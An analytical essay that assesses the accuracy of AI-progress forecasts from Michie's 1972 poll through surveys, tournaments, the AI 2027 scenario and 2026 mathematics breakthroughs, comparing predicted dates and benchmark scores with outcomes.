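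*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) puts the median answer in Michie's poll at fifty years, longer than in almost every survey since. The poll seems to have offered only about five choices, so some people who picked 50 may have been thinking of 35. Even so, 63 people answered the question, while the main database of published AI predictions has only 11 others from before 1980. Those who published predictions were a small and unusually optimistic minority, so anyone who relied on them got a skewed picture of expert opinion.

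Timing could explain some of the difference, since Michie's respondents had seen twelve more years of slow progress than Simon had in 1960. But some leading scientists had doubts in the early 1960s too. At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy, who had given the field its name, told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read print faster than a person, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

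Most early papers on AI gave no date for it. Researchers who expect a breakthrough in ten years have more reason to announce it than those who expect little for fifty years. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), from Katja Grace's research group, gives a rough guess that this difference makes public statements less than a decade more optimistic than survey answers. Its guess for the bias from asking people who chose their field because they were optimistic about it is larger, around two decades.

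*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five such predictions and found that experts were generally overconfident, but famous cases are an unrepresentative sample.

Michie's respondents were more cautious than Simon, but most were still too optimistic. About 59% of them chose a period of fifty years or less, counted from 1972, and strong AI had not arrived by 2022. How bad that error is depends on how confident they were, which the poll apparently didn't measure. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the article says little else about the method, and it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

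After about 1973, researchers became much more careful. Muehlhauser reports that a search for predictions of strong AI published between 1971 and 1992 found only three by individuals, two of them by Moravec. The AI boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that copied specialists' decisions in one narrow job, though people sometimes describe it as a second round of broken promises about strong AI. One such program prepared orders for new computers and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Investors who expected every expert system to do as well were disappointed, but their disappointment is weak evidence about forecasts of strong AI.

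### Ninety-five dates

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study did the most to damage the reputation of AI forecasters. It used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI about as capable as people. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year by which the forecaster gave a 50% chance if there was one, and the median expert's answer if the source was a survey. Michie's survey of 67 scientists therefore counted as one prediction, the same as a single remark by Minsky.

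The predicted dates varied widely, often differing by fifty years. But 34 of the 95 predictions put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years after the forecaster was writing, whatever year that was. The usual explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make the work sound important and late enough that the forecaster will have retired before anyone checks.

A person can keep saying "twenty years" in good faith, though. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has the same chance p of arriving in any given year. The median wait is the n that solves

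(1 − p)ⁿ = ½

and p = 3.4% gives 20 years. If AI hasn't arrived a year later and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the median is still 20 years away. This defence works only if nothing happens that should change p. A forecaster who has watched ten years of research, good or bad, ought to have learned something from it.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", the suggestion that people predict that AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predicted dates were spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of the expected death, about 17% would fall in that window by chance, so there is no sign of the law.

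Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and the waits they predicted were similar to those in the others. Armstrong and Sotala took this similarity as a reason to distrust newer forecasts. It is a weak reason, because the failures were bound to include many short waits. A prediction made in 1990, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 22 years away.

The sample is also narrower than it looks. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts by individuals in one version of the list came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. The people who built the database belonged to some of the same social circles. If they had known more machine learning researchers, they might have found quite different predictions.

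### A misread column

The study's most damaging finding was that experts' predicted dates looked just like non-experts'. In 2016 Grace reported on the AI Impacts blog that the finding rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

The paper's published data had no column for who was an expert. One column marked predictions based on "expert authority", meaning that the forecaster gave no argument beyond an expert's judgement. It contained 62 predictions and excluded 33, exactly the numbers of "experts" and "non-experts" in the paper. An AI researcher who used a model to explain a date therefore counted as a non-expert, while Darrach, the journalist from *Life*, counted as an expert. Five people, including Good, Moravec and Kurzweil, were in both groups. Given this sorting, it is not surprising that the groups made similar predictions.

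Armstrong also sorted the predictions by who made them. The groups included AGI researchers, who work directly on general intelligence, and other AI researchers, who mostly work on narrower problems.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

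The claim that experts and laypeople predict alike therefore doesn't hold. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict a wait of 10 to 25 years, and half of the outsiders predicted more than 75. The AGI researchers may have known more, or they may have entered the field because they already thought success was near. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, so it doesn't establish that they were better forecasters. The sample is also very small, with only 95 predictions split among four groups.

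The correction does not change the finding of wide disagreement, which never depended on the column, or the result about forecasters' deaths. The cluster remains but is weaker. Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the outsiders, but AI Impacts finds little evidence that a bias causes it.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

Grace's first survey, in 2016, did not rely on people who volunteered predictions because they had something to announce. She and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The survey is easier to grade than the older predictions because its questions covered 32 specific milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, as well as HLMI.

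In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked the milestones in 2023. He counted six that AI had reached sooner than the median researcher expected and six that came later or were overdue. Several predictions were very close. The researchers had predicted that AI would write an essay good enough for a high-school history class in 2023, and Alexander judged that it did. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been nearly sure that AI would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

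The count of six and six is somewhat uncertain. By the dates in Alexander's table, eight milestones were late. AI reached three of them after the median date and had not yet reached the other five. A second table in the same essay lists two of the six early milestones, transcribing speech and building a 3D model from video, as not yet achieved. But no reasonable recount would show that researchers in 2016 had been badly overoptimistic about the next seven years.

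A larger problem is that in 2023 nobody could yet grade the forecasts for the hardest milestones. A milestone with a median date in the 2050s couldn't be late by 2023, and it could be early only if something extraordinary happened. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066. An OpenAI model disproved a famous 1946 conjecture in May 2026, so that date looks forty years too late. The median date for matching the best students in the Putnam, a difficult North American mathematics competition, was 2051, and AI that solves Millennium Prize problems has very probably reached that milestone too.

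The researchers were somewhat too optimistic about laundry and telephone banking and far too cautious about mathematics, so averaging their errors would make their judgement look better than it was.

### The same questions in 2022

In summer 2022 Grace asked the same questions of a new group chosen the same way, and about 740 people answered. Their answers make the 2016 survey's success look partly like luck.

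By the time Alexander checked, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all sooner than the 2022 median. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. He also points out that none came late, but none could have, because the earliest median in the new survey was 2024 and he was writing in 2023.

Some of the nine milestones had already happened when the researchers answered. An AI had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this to happen in 2027. They may have assumed they had misunderstood the question, since they would not expect to be asked to predict a past event. ChatGPT is a fairer test because it came out about three months after the survey closed. Judges decided that it met five of the milestones. The researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years, so their estimates were at least 16 times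 too long.

Alexander's explanation is that many respondents were choosing a number of years away instead of a date. If people say "about six years" for any fairly hard problem, they will say it in 2016 and again in 2022. If the problem is then solved in 2022 or 2023, the first answer will look brilliant and the second foolish. The median predicted dates would have stayed the same between the surveys if researchers had kept their dates, and moved six years later if they had kept the same number of years away. The typical milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two.

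In response to some of the news, the experts brought their predicted dates forward, from 2066 to 2037 for publishable theorems and from 2051 to 2027 for the Putnam. But their dates for most milestones moved further away, even though six years of unusually fast progress should have brought them closer.

The answers about strong AI were even less reliable. In the 2016 survey, the median date was 2061 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) but 2138 for the automation of every occupation, the same kind of split as in the 2023 survey. Accuracy on school essays is therefore a poor reason to trust the same person's date for HLMI, and the errors of 2022 don't show that the date is too late.

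### Metaculus before ChatGPT

In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for a tournament on Metaculus in which trained forecasters competed for prize money on 111 questions about AI progress. The questions covered test scores, computing power, the number of research papers and economic measures such as the value of technology companies, over periods from six months to more than six years. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

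The combined forecasts were only slightly better than guessing. On Metaculus's version of the logarithmic score, a forecast that spreads probability evenly over all the allowed values scores zero, and higher is better. These forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this kind on the site, and about 30% scored below zero. Having more forecasters on a question made no difference to accuracy, and forecasts were no less accurate on questions that ran for about two years than on those that ran for less than one.

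The low score could be due to difficult questions as easily as to poor forecasting. A smaller series on AI from 2019 and 2020, answered by Metaculus's best forecasters and AI safety specialists, averaged 1.77 on the 11 questions that asked for a number. Alexander cites another comparison, of yes-or-no questions, in which Metaculus beat a simple statistical rule on AI, but by less than on other subjects.

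The 69 forecasts showed no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but Prieto found two errors that cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on standard tests, and overestimated the growth in computing power and in the number of papers. Their forecasts of the economic measures were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

The overestimates matter less for strong AI than the underestimates of test scores, which are a closer measure of what AI can do. One of the computing questions used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in any six months depends on conference deadlines. Pushing every date back because Simon and Minsky were too optimistic would have made the test-score forecasts worse.

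## How predictions made since 2022 have turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and experts to answer questions about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, thirty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they made their forecasts just before language models became famous.

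### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. A summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities both groups had assigned to four things that later happened.

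| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong. If they were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. Treated as a single piece of evidence, they favour the experts by about 2.8 to 1, so the right figure lies somewhere between the two.

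But the AI experts may not have understood AI any better than the superforecasters did. Climate experts also expected more progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, and this made their forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 60 times the real amount, while the superforecasters' was 32 times. A tendency to expect more progress in one's own field would explain both groups' results.

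The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. "No change" was a very good guess on many of the questions because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, but it would have been a terrible guess on the four AI questions.

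Teams of participants wrote down their reasons. Hadshar, who described the tournament's AI dates together with the institute, quotes one team's explanation of why its members disagreed. Some extended the trend of the previous year or two, while others pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions that had overlooked obstacles. Simon's and Minsky's failed predictions may therefore have helped make forecasters too cautious in 2022.

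The tournament's long-range forecasts have not yet resolved. The median superforecaster expected a single system to pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with hostile judges and an old Atari game, in 2060, while the median expert expected this in 2046. These dates are no firmer than the ones in Grace's surveys. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, but in a follow-up survey, a larger group of them gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The follow-up defined AGI as AI that can cheaply replace all human labour or change the world as much as that would.

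The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the short-range questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. The organisers had hoped to learn from the short-range questions whose long-range views to trust, but so far they have not been able to.

### People who expected fast progress

Most of the 421 people who answered the AI Digest's survey about 2025 had found it through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Almost three-quarters said they had worked on or studied AI, mostly for five years or less. Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the answers, compared the median forecasts with what actually happened.

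| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
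| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time people were answering. The RE-Bench result is also uncertain, because it comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and stronger models might have scored higher. Even so, these medians were much closer to the actual results than the tournament's forecasts, which covered nearly three years instead of one.

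Cybench was the only test that respondents predicted badly. Some hadn't extended the trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date and partly because respondents underestimated growth. The starting figure of $4.7 billion used a number for OpenAI from August 2024, but the companies were at about $6.4 billion by the end of that year, which accounts for a factor of about 1.4. Respondents' growth estimates account for another factor of about 1.4, since their median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold and it grew about 4.8-fold.

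Respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its official ratings of the dangers from its own models. By Epoch AI's reading, the ratings rose in all three areas that OpenAI still rated at the end of the year. The median forecast of a rise was 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Together, these forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for each area would have earned.

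People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher test scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, by an amount that chance could easily explain. Hardly anyone in the survey was a sceptic, and most of the later group expected HLMI in the 2030s, so the result doesn't show that sceptics did as well as believers. It does mean that forecasting test scores accurately for a year is a poor reason to prefer someone's date for strong AI.

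### How fast is reality moving compared with *AI 2027*?

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI agents improve through 2025 and 2026, take over programming, and lead to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. These estimates are consistent if the probability peaks early and trails off over many later years.

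In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario with a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. They calculated it by finding the point in the scenario that matches the latest real figure, then dividing the time the scenario took to get there by the time it really took. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. Its valuation reached $500 billion in June in the scenario and in October in reality, which is two months compared with six, so the multiplier is about a third.

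Combining the multipliers takes judgement because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. To keep computing power from dominating, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Their headline figure of 65% is harsher than the plain average or the median, and they deserve some credit for choosing it.

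The team had also drawn its published curve incorrectly. METR's 80% time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. Readers who had seen only that graph would reasonably think progress was well behind the forecast.

In the scenario, the rapid climb to superintelligence starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, reaching that point would take 32 months, which moves the start to December 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months, which moves the start to August 2027.

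In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace of progress to about 75% of the scenario's. Because that figure is an average since April 2025, recent progress sped up more than the increase suggests. If progress averaged 65% of the scenario's pace over the first nine months and 75% over the first fifteen, it averaged about 90% over the last six. This calculation is rough because the July figure was preliminary. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%, but they had dropped some old predictions about test scores and computing power, so that range isn't strictly comparable with the original 65%.

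Outsiders graded the scenario differently. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, put progress about one month behind the scenario after six months, or around 83% of the predicted pace. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures such as test scores and data centres, while the speed-up AI gave to AI research was only 17% of the predicted level. One of the graders replied that company revenue, a better sign of real usefulness, had since overtaken the scenario's prediction.

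The 17% came more from misjudging the starting point than from misjudging the rate of change. The team wrote the scenario before METR published the experiment in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, so they overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project said that AI's help had grown a good deal during 2025, but only to about the level they had thought it started from.

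By November, Lifland and colleagues put this measure five months ahead of the scenario, because METR's estimate for Anthropic implied that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. One estimate for one company doesn't prove that the whole scenario is back on schedule. But everything later in the scenario depends on this step, and a grader who had stopped at the 17% would have drawn the wrong conclusion about it.

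The scenario did worse on politics. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, but by August 2026 it had apparently not done so. The authors called their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error. They had also predicted that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real gap was two months at most. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a 2024 essay that also predicted AGI by 2027. It marks three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as open and two as too early to grade. The one clear miss was the prediction that freely available models would fade, and this error matters most for the essay's claims about international rivalry.

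### Forecasts that events overtook

The experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel still underestimated the pace of AI progress in 2026, although they could see the recent trend. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the best 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. METR's figure had passed 3 hours before the survey closed.

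The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours by 31 December required the horizon to double about every seven months from the 1.5 hours measured when the survey opened. METR had found that same rate for the years up to 2025. At the newer rate of doubling every four months, the forecast would have been about 6.4 hours. The panel seems to have sensibly extended the seven-month trend, which had already ended.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted six hours, which seemed on course in October. Most of his other forecasts were too low, though higher than most of the panel's. He expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% a year earlier. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined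 revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also tended to add where he should have multiplied. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, a forecaster who adds two points every half-year expects 8% a year later, while one who keeps doubling expects 16%. Doubling is the better guess while scores are low, though it can't continue for long on a test that stops at 100%.

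Hedging between the two trends was reasonable in early 2025, when nobody had much data on the faster one, but it would be hard to justify now. Todd, who argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, also has an interest in concluding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress. But the institute publishes the panel's forecasts, so anyone can check them against the scores.

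### Mathematics

In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated in a survey when AI would solve an open problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis is also a Millennium problem, and many mathematicians would call it the most important open question in their subject.

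The researchers expected to wait about 29 years, some 17 times longer than the 21 months it took. A researcher who gave AI a 50% chance of succeeding by 2054, and the same chance in every year, would have given it about a 4% chance by September 2026. Bad luck could explain one miss like that, but it is a poor explanation for so many errors in one direction, and the tournament's participants, the LEAP panel and Todd all made the same kind of mistake about mathematics.

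A few people expected too much. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, a prediction jessicata marks as false. His forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better), while a forecast of 4% would have scored almost zero. Yet OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem only nine months after McLau's deadline. A mathematician choosing a research topic in 2024 would have been far better off believing McLau than the median researcher.

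OpenAI's own forecast was too cautious. In another statement that jessicata collected in 2025, the company expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. By October 2026, it had hundreds of mathematical results to publish.

Todd had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to come up with new ideas. Many people who doubt that AI can take over AI research assume the same gap today. The results in mathematics should make them less sure of it, although a proof is unusually easy to check, unlike a research programme.

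### Were company leaders only a little too early?

According to Todd, company leaders were almost the only people who expected too much, and they were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months is hard to test on the claims that matter most. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human within about 20 months. The rule allows tripling that wait, which would extend the deadline to April 2029, so this prediction can't disprove the rule for more than two years, though by any ordinary standard the prediction has already missed.

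Musk's later predictions don't improve his record. His prediction for the end of 2026 has less than a month left, and in August he made a similar one for the end of 2027. If the August claim means roughly the same thing as his 2024 claim, the wait he expected shortened by only four months, from about 20 to about 16, during 28 months of very rapid progress.

Other leaders' predictions were also far off. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in 2025 that by the end of 2026 we would "basically have" AI that can act over "infinitely long time horizons". The best models now manage tasks that take a person about a week, but not reliably. Emad Mostaque, the former head of Stability AI, thought that by 2026 AI would probably do any screen-based job better, faster and more cheaply than a person, but companies still employ a great many people in such jobs.

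AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most publicized predictions. By August it had graded five and counted one success, the forecast of a gold medal at the mathematics Olympiad. One of the four misses was a forecast about radiologists with a 2021 deadline. The others were Musk's date, Amodei's forecast about 90% of code, and the claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The verdict on Altman's claim is debatable, because Lifland and Kokotajlo graded a very similar statement in their scenario, that AI systems would function more like employees in 2025, as fairly accurate.

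Predictions that attract attention are a biased sample, and jessicata warns of this bias in a collection of eleven predictions about 2025. Nine were wrong or mostly wrong, and eight of those overestimated AI. The bias also complicates Todd's comparison between groups, because the superforecasters had to answer the organisers' questions, while the leaders chose their own subjects and mostly spoke about things they expected to be dramatic.

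Todd's claim holds up best for short-range, specific statements about software, such as Amodei's. It hasn't held for statements that AI would soon surpass everyone at everything. The next good test is Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research notes that one of Anthropic's founders confirmed this view in September 2025. One reader of jessicata's list thought the prediction covered only tasks that prize winners finish in hours, days or perhaps weeks, not the years of work behind a prize. Anthropic has a fair chance of being right on that reading, at least in mathematics, but a poor chance on the reading most people would give it.

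### Growing revenue in an ordinary economy

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on output and employment by now. In 2025, jessicata recorded a prediction that Manus, an AI agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Nothing like that has happened. David Patterson, also on jessicata's list, said there was "zero chance" that AI capable of doing all jobs would fail to arrive by the end of 2026. If Patterson meant this literally, the forecast will get an infinitely bad logarithmic score when the year ends in four weeks, because it gave the actual outcome a probability of zero.

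Forecasters could greatly underestimate AI companies' revenue and still be right about the economy because the companies started so small. Revenue of $100 billion a year is about a third of one percent of American output. AI use has also spread faster than most of the LEAP panel expected, but it still covers a small part of working life. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, compared with the panel's forecast of 4%.

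The economy can't stay unchanged if AI revenue keeps growing as it did in 2025. Multiplying $100 billion by 4.8 each year gives about $2.3 trillion by July 2028, or roughly 7% of American output, although customers abroad would pay some of it. Lifland and colleagues expect growth to slow, and it may slow a lot. Still, anyone who predicts that the present trend will continue and that the economy will look the same in 2029 has to explain where the money will come from.

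Correct predictions about the economy so far are little evidence of forecasting skill, because almost everyone made them. They are also weak evidence against early dates for strong AI. In 2025, for example, Matthew Barnett said he didn't expect American growth above 15% in any year up to 2029, but did expect *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until about then.

### Who was early and who was late

| Type of question | Expected too little | About right | Expected too much |
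|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Tournament participants, most of the LEAP panel, Todd | AI Digest respondents, except on hacking | *AI 2027*, on repairing software |
| Unsolved mathematics | Researchers surveyed in 2024, Todd, OpenAI | Schmidt, give or take two months | McLau |
| AI company revenue | AI Digest respondents, LEAP superforecasters, *AI 2027* by late 2026 | *AI 2027* in 2025 | Possibly Todd, for the end of 2026 |
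| AI better than people at everything | | | Musk, Mostaque |
| Output and employment | | Nearly everyone | A few commentators |
| Politics and public attention | | | AI Digest respondents, *AI 2027* |

People mostly expected too little when predicting a single number that was already growing fast. They expected too much when the event needed governments, employers or voters to change, or when AI had to be good at everything at once. That last condition is much harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose strong AI requires ten separate skills, each with an 80% chance of arriving by 2027. If the skills are independent, the chance of having all ten by then is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A forecaster can therefore underestimate progress on almost every skill and still predict strong AI too early.

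This also explains how Musk and the superforecasters could both be wrong about the same two years. AI became superhuman at some kinds of mathematics far sooner than the superforecasters expected, but it is still not better than everyone at everything.

Superforecasters were the most cautious group in the 2022 tournament, but their views have since shifted more than the experts' have. On LEAP's ten-point scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their average by 0.39 points, compared with 0.20 for the experts. In 2026 they also gave an earlier date than the experts for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks. The criticism that superforecasters underestimate the pace of AI progress was fair for their 2022 forecasts but may not apply to their current ones.

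The next large group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and five AI experts gave it 9%. A yes will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, which is hardly any evidence.
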